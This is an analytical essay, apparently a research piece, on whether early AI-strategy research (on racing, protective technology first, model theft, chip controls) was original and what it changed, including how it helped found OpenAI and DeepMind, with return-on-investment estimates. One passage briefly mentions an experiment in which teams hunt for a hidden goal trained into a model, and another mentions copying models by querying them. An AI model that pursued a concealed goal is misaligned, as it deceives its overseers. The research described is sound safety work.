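The best record of what insiders thought about originality is Max Daniel's 2020 discussion of major insights since 2015. Daniel illustrated his high standard with earlier insights that met it, such as the idea that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He called the unilateralist's curse "borderline". When someone suggested the importance of coordination failures as a recent insight, he replied that it seemed much older and pointed to the 2013 racing paper. In a remark he himself marked as snarky, he said the suggestion that people should build a field of AI policy was extremely obvious to anyone who wasn't unreasonably confident that AI would take off very fast.

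Tobias Baumann cared less about who first mentioned an idea than about whether a community knew it. His example was patient philanthropy, investing money now to give away more later. Robin Hanson had written about it in 2011, and Benjamin Franklin had arguably practised it in 1790, but Baumann still considered recent work on it a significant contribution.

The comments on this example show how hard it is to settle whether an insight was original. Michael Dickens credited the economist Philip Trammell with a new argument for waiting. Carl Shulman replied that people had discussed it since before effective altruism began. Trammell asked for a source, and Shulman cited a 2012 blog post, adding that people had also made the point in private discussions. Trammell said the post made a different point, and asked Shulman to publish any other unpublished insights so that others wouldn't have to rediscover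 them. Shulman replied that he had cited the post only to show what people had in mind at the time.

Shulman may well have remembered correctly. But a claim that everybody already knew something needs a dated text as evidence, just as a claim to have been first does, and outsiders can't use an idea that circulates only in private conversation. This supports Baumann, as does another comment in which Shulman described *Superintelligence* as "a polished presentation and elaboration of a set of ideas already locally known". The book was therefore only modestly original, according to a man who had worked with its author. It reached far more people than the blogs and conversations it drew on.

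Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that an insight has no single date of origin. Someone may suggest it as a joke, then somebody takes it seriously, then a few colleagues believe it, and years later a better write-up makes it respectable. Daniel added that a study of nearly 25 million scientific papers had found "sleeping beauties", papers that attract wide attention only after decades, in every field. One of them was Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on artificial neural networks.

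Participants also disagreed about what the lack of recent insights implied. Stefan Schubert thought it showed that the early research had been good enough to find most of the important ideas quickly. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy put more weight on the newness of the subject, which meant that some ideas were easy to find. If so, other people should soon have found them too.

### Did outsiders get there on their own?

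The test is whether defence analysts, security engineers, economists or others outside the group applied the same ideas to AI without learning them from it, and how much later. The table excludes Drexler and Gubrud, whose work the strategists had read. (Drexler himself later joined the Future of Humanity Institute.)

| Claim | Strategists apply it to AI | Outsiders apply it to AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
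| Protective technology first | Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | A Pentagon contest for automatic software repair, 2013 | 1 year |
| Racing erodes safety | Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Kaspersen, 2016 | 3 years, with doubts |
| Independent actors release too much | Bostrom and colleagues, 2013 | No clear case | Unknown |
| Developers should expect theft | Bostrom, 2014 | Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | 2 years |
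| Hardware is a point of control | Branwen, 2012 | Hwang, 2018 | 6 years |
| States will intervene | Shulman, 2009 | The US government, 1983 | 26 years earlier |

The last row counts against the strategists' originality, because a state had entered what it saw as an AI race before most of them had finished school. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Strategic Computing, partly because Japan had announced a national project to build intelligent computers. The programme spent about $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence for uses such as self-driving vehicles and assistants for pilots.

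DARPA also ran the contest in the first row, which invited teams to build systems that would find and patch software flaws without human help, because attackers were moving faster than the people repairing the flaws. The contest promoted protective technology, but DARPA stated no general principle about the order in which capabilities should arrive.

The outsiders deserve more credit on theft than the two-year gap suggests. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who were computer security researchers, showed that a customer could copy some commercial machine learning models just by sending them questions and studying the answers. Those models were far simpler than today's, but the method is closely related to the distillation that American agencies complained about ten years later. The best-known warnings from AI strategists concentrated on break-ins.

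The evidence on racing is the hardest to interpret. In June 2016, Kaspersen, an expert on international security at the World Economic Forum, warned about military competition in AI in *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race*. But a year earlier, thousands of researchers had signed an open letter warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which had close ties to the strategists, organised the letter, so her warning may not have been independent. Tomasik wrote in December 2013 that an AI arms race could make governments take more risks, but he belonged to a group close to the strategists. When the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled a race for general AI in 2018, they already knew the 2013 paper. By the time RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by experts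 on technology and national security, the idea was too widespread to trace where each author had got it.

This kind of contamination makes the gaps look too short, because some apparent outsiders had heard the idea from the group. The gaps can also look too long, because a delay of several years may mean that outsiders had no need for an idea yet, not that it was hard to think of. A security engineer in 2005 had no reason to think about stolen AI models, since hardly any were worth stealing. Once companies started selling access to models, engineers soon found out how to copy them.

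On this evidence, Cotra's explanation fits the claims about theft and states better than Schubert's does. The claim about the curse best supports Schubert's explanation, because the winner's curse had been well known for 40 years and nobody else seems to have applied it to the release of AI.

### Obvious afterwards

Joy complained in 2000 that people who knew about the dangers kept telling him there was nothing new in them. People can say the same about any correct claim, because almost anything looks obvious once it has happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

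Drexler, however, published his arguments about shields, leads and secrecy in 1986, so it doesn't take hindsight to see that someone could have thought of them before 2002. The hindsight objection has more force where no earlier version of a claim exists. Patent courts face the same problem when they decide whether an invention was obvious, and they look for evidence from the time, such as whether experts doubted the invention or others had tried and failed to make it.

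By that standard, the warning about theft was obvious, since hardly anyone doubted it. The principle of developing protective technology first was less obvious, because Joy had read Drexler's book twice and still thought that shields were a mistake. The claim about hardware contradicted the field's classics. In the experiments on the unilateralist's curse, people did not become more cautious as their group grew, so most had evidently not worked out the curse's main lesson themselves.

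## What the claims changed, for better and worse

To find out whether the six claims changed what people did, original or not, we have to trace each one from the people who held it to the people who made a decision, and look for other reasons behind that decision. An effect is documented if a dated text or court record ties the claim to the decision. It is plausible if people who held the claim were in a position to act on it but other causes could explain the result. It is a guess if the case for it rests mainly on imagining what would have happened without the claim.

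### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

On 10 April 2018 The Next Web (2018) reported that OpenAI had published a charter promising to back off if another developer seemed about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

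Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging projects in 2013. In their model, if two rival teams merge, the remaining team has no competitor and therefore no reason to cut back on safety.

Dario Amodei, then a safety lead at OpenAI, argued for the clause in his notes, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents. Amodei had debated AI risk with MIRI's director in October 2013, the month the racing paper appeared, so he probably knew the argument. The influence of ideas about racing on the Charter's text is therefore about as well documented as this kind of influence can be, although OpenAI cited nobody.

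Its influence on OpenAI's behaviour is less clear. Preserving the clause was Amodei's top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal closed he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the clause as a safeguard in 2023. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, lists it among the commitments that survived the 2025 restructuring.

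Then, in April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) promised only that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) points out that the Charter's promise to step aside is missing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear which document applies.

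The obvious candidate for OpenAI's help is now Anthropic, which Amodei runs and which Karpf described in September as winning the race. OpenAI has kept competing. This doesn't strictly break its promise, because OpenAI gets to judge whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. But a promise this open to interpretation would not reassure a competitor, and in the racing model a promise helps only if the other teams believe it.

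The principle of putting protective technology first had a similar fate at OpenAI. In its 2023 post, OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase, close to what Muehlhauser and Salamon had advised in 2012. That summer it pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence. According to the New Yorker, the team got 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it.

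### Publishing less

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in the future. The idea predates the Charter. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, somebody sent Elon Musk a blog post by Scott Alexander, a writer in the circle around MIRI. Alexander argued that publishing everything would help careless developers if AI capability jumped suddenly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied to Musk and the other founders that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, but he thought sharing was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the emails in 2024.

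Three years after that exchange, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing when it withheld GPT-2. This is the best-documented effect in this area, because dated texts connect an argument from the strategists' blogs to a policy, and the policy to a particular release.

The effect was less clearly good. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credits it for OpenAI's practice of releasing its systems in steps so that society can adjust to each one.

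OpenAI also considered competition, not just safety, when it decided what to release. Willison quotes an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022, which became public in Musk's lawsuit. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The same wish to weaken rivals might also lead a company to keep a model secret.

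### From Oxford to the chip rules

The claim about computing hardware reached the American government partly through people who went to work there. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute and later became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019. In 2020 Khan and Mann, who worked at CSET, explained why the US and its allies could control the supply of AI chips.

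Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the October 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Matheny and two future White House technology advisers, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan.

It is plausible that these people changed the rules, but this isn't documented the way their careers are. The Biden administration made the decision, and it had other reasons to do so. In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny worked for the commission too, so its advice isn't independent of CSET's. The first Trump administration provides better evidence of what would have happened anyway. It began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep ASML's most advanced machines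 out of China, so officials with no connection to Oxford had found the most important chokepoint before CSET opened.

Some controls on Chinese chipmaking were therefore likely even without CSET. Its most plausible contribution was to make them cover AI chips more systematically and arrive sooner, though how much sooner is a guess.

Open Philanthropy paid for a good deal of this. Transformer notes that the foundation funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had also given OpenAI $30 million. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, which Transformer discloses. An official in 2022 who heard similar advice from a think tank, a research institute and a congressional aide might have thought that three independent sources agreed.

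### Security promises and careers

Some developers have written RAND's security levels into their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, used them in February 2025 to state how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. These frameworks document the influence of RAND's 2024 report, but it is only plausible that Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post influenced the report itself. Their employer funded RAND, and Ladish and Heim continued the argument in between. However, RAND advises the US military and would very likely have considered espionage without the post.

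People who retrain rarely publish their reasons, so the post's effect on careers is harder to trace, and its size is still a guess. Anthropic's security team grew after 2022, which might be because the post inspired a generation of security engineers, but could equally be because the company could by then afford to hire them and had far more to protect from theft. A survey asking security staff at AI companies what first drew them to the work could help separate these explanations.

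### How warnings helped to found the companies

The case that the early research did harm starts with DeepMind. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. They used the occasion to reach Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, and Thiel's fund became one of their first big investors. Few other investors at the time wanted to hear about general AI.

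OpenAI's founders had read the strategists' work. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and early in 2015 Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, someone other than Google should do it first, so he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

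Bostrom had argued in much the same way in 2002 that bans would fail, so people should try to influence who builds the technology and when. Altman may not have got the idea from Bostrom, but he had read the book in which Bostrom repeated the argument at length.

Musk told a more personal version under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI for betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit (Fortune, 2026). He testified that he had asked Google's Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", Musk said (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). According to evidence filed before the trial, Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

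Musk had an obvious interest in a noble founding story. The jury sided with OpenAI because he sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account is right. The emails are better evidence, since they predate the lawsuit by years.

In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Tech Emails includes the message in its index of the trial exhibits. It shows that these founders were moved most by the early claim that one project would leave everyone else behind and rule the world, which is the claim that has fared worst so far. Someone who expected several companies to stay within a few months of each other would have had less reason to start another one.

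In terms of the 2013 model, OpenAI's founders accepted a more dangerous race in order to avoid a single winner. That choice looks foolish under the model, which leaves out the founders' main concern of what a lone winner might do with its power.

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted OpenAI shut down, so the ranking shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the emails and the history of DeepMind's funding support the substance of his claim.

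Judging by the sums involved, the warnings also seem to have had most effect on funding for AI labs, rather than for safety research. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years to fund OpenAI. Each year's amount was about 11 times what the whole world had spent on AI safety in 2014.

### Did they start the race earlier?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long funded work on AI risk, led their first large investment round in 2021. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj argues that people like them built the essential parts of what they feared. He points to training from human feedback and to scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and compute. He thinks nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on one training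 run without such formulas.

He cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI came to build the successor to GPT-2. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model. Many colleagues doubted this would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually, but other leaders supported Amodei, and he got his way.

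This is the best evidence of acceleration, because it describes a particular decision, a person who cared about AI risk, and colleagues who wanted to go slower. But neither the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 nor the transformer, which Google's researchers published in 2017, came from AI strategy. Google also had the money, chips and staff to build large language models and was already building them, though it was slower to offer them to the public. Safety-minded founders may therefore have changed when the public race began more than the technology's general direction. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.

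He suggests the field should have kept quiet, as Szilard first tried with fission. But Szilard's attempt failed within weeks, and silence about AI would have had to last much longer, with many more people able to break it.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether it was good that AI companies had founders who shared their concern. Some think companies whose leaders take the danger seriously are much better than leaving AI to hedge funds or to Google alone. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch wrecked a growing spirit of cooperation and turned AI into a contest over who would own it.

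The claims' influence on the founders is documented, and it plausibly made the race start earlier, but nobody can say with any confidence whether by six months or five years.

### A warning that became a sales pitch

The early strategists described races in order to prevent them. Companies then found that talking about a race helped them get things from the government. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

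According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

Transformer's investigation, which draws on a forthcoming paper, shows how many different requests the argument has supported:

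- Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China.
- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data.
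- Anthropic wants stricter chip controls so that America wins, while Nvidia wants looser ones, also so that America wins.

An argument that supports both sides of a question is little help to a politician. It isn't always decisive either. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, his main objection in the veto message was that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them.

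Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, three ideas became popular among Biden administration officials: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase from *Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay spread similar ideas. He then started an investment fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that profits from the build-out he had called for.

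The lobbying would probably have happened without any of them. It began after China published its national AI plan in 2017, and defence contractors have long warned about foreign rivals. Some of the loudest people making the race argument reject the strategists' views. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet the administration he worked for talked about winning the race as much as the previous one did. The early research gave one group of officials a reason to think that coming second would be fatal, but a commercial motive was enough for most companies.

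The harm is easier to show than the cause. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its plan, declaring a race for global dominance in the opening line. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper and used to help run the Future of Humanity Institute, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself, a worry Tomasik's friend had in 2013.

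### Right about AI, and then what?

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference, where he found people talking more about AI than about global poverty. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), he wrote that he had been obviously wrong.

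Matthews had assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. They turned out to be worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had thought. He now has much more trust in the people who warned about AI, and points out that Aschenbrenner's forecast of $520 billion in AI infrastructure spending for 2026 was too low, since companies were on course to spend $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews isn't a neutral convert, though that doesn't make him wrong. He now works for the former Open Philanthropy, and Claire Zabel, who co-wrote the 2019 security post, commented on his draft.

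Critics replied that predicting AI's importance and improving its outcome are different achievements. One critic asked what the movement had added to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, which had made dangerous AI familiar long before. He could not name a breakthrough MIRI had made in 25 years. He thought companies would have studied how their models work even if nobody had encouraged them to, because customers don't want a product nobody understands.

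Defenders answered by pointing to better-staffed government AI security institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and training programmes that have brought many people into the field, many of them for lower pay. 80,000 Hours adds that Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to a major report that called for AI regulation.

Another reader noticed that the critic had asked whether the world was safer, while the defenders had shown only that organisations existed that might make it safer. One defender replied that AI had not yet been able to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. This is fair, but the benefits remain unproven.

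They also argued about an experiment in which four teams looked for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send the model questions did not. The defenders saw this as progress in detecting dangerous AI, while the critic compared it to killing cancer cells in a dish.

The effects people cite in this argument rest on very uneven evidence:

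| Effect | Who decided | What else pushed the same way | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause on racing | OpenAI's leaders | The wish to attract idealistic staff | Documented for the text, but not for later behaviour |
| Withholding GPT-2 | OpenAI's leaders | Publicity, competition | Documented |
| Chip controls of 2022 | Biden administration | Military rivalry, older embargoes | Plausible |
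| Security levels in safety frameworks | Developers | Theft, customers | Documented from RAND onwards, plausible before |
| Careers in AI security | Individuals | High pay, growing companies | Guess |
| Founding of OpenAI | Altman, Musk and others | Rivalry with Google | Documented |
| Earlier start of the race | Founders and investors | The success of deep learning | Plausible, with the size a guess |
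| Lobbying about China | Companies | Profit, China's 2017 plan | Plausible for the vocabulary, weak for the rest |

The founding of OpenAI is among the best-documented effects in the table and the one critics most often count as harm. The institutes and trained people are also real effects, but they affect safety only through what they go on to do. Matthews's lesson, that people should listen to those who foresaw AI's importance, is sound for forecasts but less reliable for deciding what to do next. Altman, Musk and Amodei all took advanced AI seriously years before most people with money did, and each now runs a company competing to build it.

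## Estimating the return on the early research

If the early research improved some decisions and worsened others, its return is the difference between the two, minus what it cost.

### Counting the years saved

Somebody else would probably have thought of most useful ideas sooner or later, so research rarely deserves credit for everything that follows from one. It can still make people adopt the idea earlier. The net return is then

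*R* = *T* × *V* × *s* − *p* × *H* − *C*

Here *T* is how many years earlier people adopted the idea, *V* is the value of each of those years, and *s* is the share of the speed-up due to the research rather than to journalists, companies or other researchers. The chance that the research did serious harm is *p*, the size of that harm is *H*, and the cost is *C*.

If *T* counts only the time that this research saved, *s* should be 1, because a smaller share would discount the benefit twice. A smaller share makes sense only when *T* counts the time saved by all causes together.

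The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, the research cost $10 million and led people to adopt an idea two years earlier, with each year worth $100 million. The research may also have brought forward the race to build advanced AI, at a cost to the world of $1 billion.

| Share owed to the research | Chance of the harm | Benefit | Expected harm | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | $50 million | $0 | $40 million |
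| 2% | 0% | $4 million | $0 | −$6 million |
| 25% | 1% | $50 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| 25% | 5% | $50 million | $50 million | −$10 million |

If there is no risk of harm, the research is worthwhile once its share reaches 5%. With a share of 25%, it stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 4%.

### What the research cost

The Future of Humanity Institute received about £4.4 million up to 2016 from the funders Sandberg lists, or about $7 million at $1.60 to the pound, a typical rate for those years. This total includes some money for 2015 and 2016 but leaves out an EU grant for work on human enhancement. About 60% came from Oxford's Martin School. The rest came from private donors and from Amlin, a reinsurer that wanted to know whether insurers relying on the same catastrophe models might fail together.

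MIRI spent $4.6 million from 2010 to 2014, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. It was much smaller before that. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's study of MIRI's tax forms, shows that MIRI ended 2004 with about $32,000 and received $323,000 from three people in 2007. If MIRI spent $2 million in its first ten years, which is a guess, the two institutes together cost about $14 million.

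Much of this money went to things other than research on AI strategy. The Oxford institute spent its first years mostly on other subjects. MIRI ran annual conferences, started LessWrong, and worked on a programming language called Flare, which it cancelled in 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. The $10 million in the example is therefore probably too high for AI strategy alone.

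On the other hand, people worked for less than they could have earned elsewhere. In February 2011 MIRI told GiveWell (2011) that it had four full-time employees, and that the best paid, Yudkowsky, earned about $80,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. Bloggers who did much of the arguing got nothing. But errors in the budget matter little, because doubling the cost would lower the return in the first row of the table only from $40 million to $30 million.

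### Which numbers decide the answer

The years saved are harder to measure than the cost, but publication dates help. Where outsiders independently applied one of the six claims to AI, they did so one to six years after the strategists. These are gaps between publications, though, and a government may adopt an idea long after somebody publishes it, or never.

Estimating the share requires knowing who persuaded whom. Emails, court exhibits and interviews have narrowed the estimate for some of OpenAI's early decisions. For the American chip controls of 2022, a reasonable person could defend either 2% or 25%, and the table shows a loss at 2% and a large gain at 25%.

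The value of a year is the least certain part of the benefit, because nobody can measure whether adopting an idea one year earlier reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million or one in ten thousand. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, the smaller reduction makes the year worth $100 million, as in the table. The larger one makes it worth $10 billion, and even a 2% share of two such years would be worth $400 million.

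High stakes increase the possible harm from research as well as the possible benefit, so they don't by themselves make it worth funding. If the same research had a 5% chance of making the catastrophe more likely by one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $500 million, more than the $400 million gain. The result depends on whether the research reduced the danger more than it added to it, and the budget hardly matters. Warnings about AI helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, so any estimate should include some chance of harm. The harm from an earlier race depends partly on whether people would have used the extra time to prepare, which is also unknown.

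An influential idea can also be wrong, in which case *V* is negative and every year of earlier adoption is a loss. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted imminent global famine. Several governments acted on such fears, which turned out to be wildly exaggerated. In many Indian states, people had to be sterilised to get water, electricity or ration cards. Someone who counted only influence would rate Ehrlich's book as one of the most successful pieces of research on humanity's future.

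### How economists value policy research

Economists have used a similar method on subjects where they can measure more. *Assessing the Impact of Rice Policy Changes in Viet Nam* (Ryan 1999) estimated the value of a project by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). The institute's staff had surveyed more than 3,000 Vietnamese farmers, traders and millers twice and built a model of the country's food markets. Officials wanted to loosen limits on rice exports and on trade between regions, but they worried that this would threaten food supplies and widen the gap between rich and poor regions. The model suggested that it would do neither, and would raise farm prices and reduce poverty.

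The government loosened the limits between 1995 and 1997. Ryan interviewed the people involved and concluded that the research had led the government to act sooner, while allowing for the possibility that others could have given the same advice. He valued the time saved at $45 million on cautious assumptions and $91 million on optimistic ones. The research had cost less than $1 million, so it returned 56 to 114 times its cost. Even so, he credited it with only 5% to 9% of the $966 million he expected the reforms to be worth to Vietnam by 2020.

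These figures are also estimates, and they come from a favourable case. IFPRI commissioned the study and apparently chose the project because it expected a success, and Ryan warns that the choice was not random. But Ryan had a price for rice and dates for the reforms, and could ask officials what had changed their minds, whereas nobody knows how much a slightly safer race between AI companies is worth in money.

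Ryan also discounted later benefits by 5% a year, because money spent on research could have earned a return elsewhere. The discount matters a lot for ideas that take a long time to become useful. If a funder paid for the research in 2008 and the benefit arrived in 2023, the $50 million in the first row of the table would be worth only $24 million in 2008. The research would then need a share of about 10%, instead of 5%, to break even.

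### A few large successes

*Taking Stock* (Hazell and Slade, 2015) reviewed 40 years of IFPRI's work and found that the combined benefits estimated in a few country studies might exceed $1 billion, enough to cover about three quarters of everything the institute had spent since 1976. The estimates rest on strong assumptions, and Hazell coordinated IFPRI's impact assessments. Independent evaluators studied many of the institute's programmes, but few managed to quantify the benefits, so the total covers only a fraction of its research. AI strategists have collected far less evidence of their influence than IFPRI, which the review says had "simply not done an adequate job" of collecting such evidence.

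A small number of successes can pay for a whole field. Suppose 100 papers cost $100,000 each. One of them produces $40 million of benefit, two produce $5 million each, and the other 97 have no effect. The field as a whole has then cost $10 million and produced $50 million of benefit.

A critic who read ten of these papers at random would have a 73% chance of finding none that mattered, and might conclude that the field had wasted its money. A supporter who had heard only of the best paper would overestimate the return. The return also depends heavily on whether somebody else would have written the best paper, worth $40 million, at the same time. If so, the remaining benefit is $10 million, and the field has only broken even. Harm can be just as concentrated, since the damage from one paper that starts a race could outweigh the benefit of all the useful ones.

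The early research on AI probably followed this pattern. The Future of Humanity Institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but none of the earliest known versions of the six claims dates from that period. The institute also took chances on researchers. It hired them on two- or three-year contracts, and Sandberg thinks it offered perhaps 30% of them an extension.

### What the next paper is worth

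A funder deciding whether to pay for more research needs to know what the next paper will add, which can differ greatly from what the average paper has added so far. Suppose the first $1 million spent on a field produces $15.4 million of benefit, and each further million produces 70% as much as the one before. After ten million, the total benefit is $50 million, an average return of five to one. But the tenth million produced only $0.6 million, and an eleventh would produce $0.4 million. Each million after the eighth produced less benefit than it cost, even though the average return was still high.

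80,000 Hours argues that more macrostrategy research is still a good investment. It credits Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, which Anthropic now takes seriously. It also partly credits such research with shifting attention to a wider range of dangers, including the use of AI to engineer pandemics. It thinks each additional researcher could achieve a lot because so few people do this work.

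If few people work on a subject, that is weak evidence that more people would find something. 80,000 Hours admits that researchers may struggle to make progress or influence anyone, and that some of the questions may be easier to answer later with the help of better AI.

Max Daniel, who started the 2020 discussion *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy*, thought the field had found somewhat less since 2015 than one would expect of a young field, and that this should slightly lower people's estimates of the value of further research. Another participant suggested that the problem might be the researchers, who probably had much less training and experience than people in most academic fields. If the best ideas have already been found, funders should spend less, but if the researchers are inexperienced, funders should train them or hire others.

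One participant accepted that the easy discoveries were over and proposed replacing ten shallow studies of one big question with ten thorough studies of narrow questions, even though eight of those might be useless. This is a sensible approach for a field that depends on a few successes, provided that somebody identifies the useful studies.

The value of the next paper may also have risen since 2014. Governments and companies are now making large decisions about AI, so a useful idea could take effect within months. But many more people are looking for such ideas, so somebody else will probably have the same one soon. If a paper brings an idea forward by two months instead of two years, each month has to be worth twelve times as much for the benefit to stay the same.

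More money doesn't always buy more research. After *Superintelligence*, the Future of Humanity Institute won a European grant of €2 million, and Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times all the listed funding up to 2016. The institute grew to about 40 staff, but its faculty at Oxford had little capacity to process new hires and froze hiring in 2020. A large part of the 2018 grant therefore remained unspent, and another million pounds would have achieved almost nothing. Sandberg advises funders that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than large sums.
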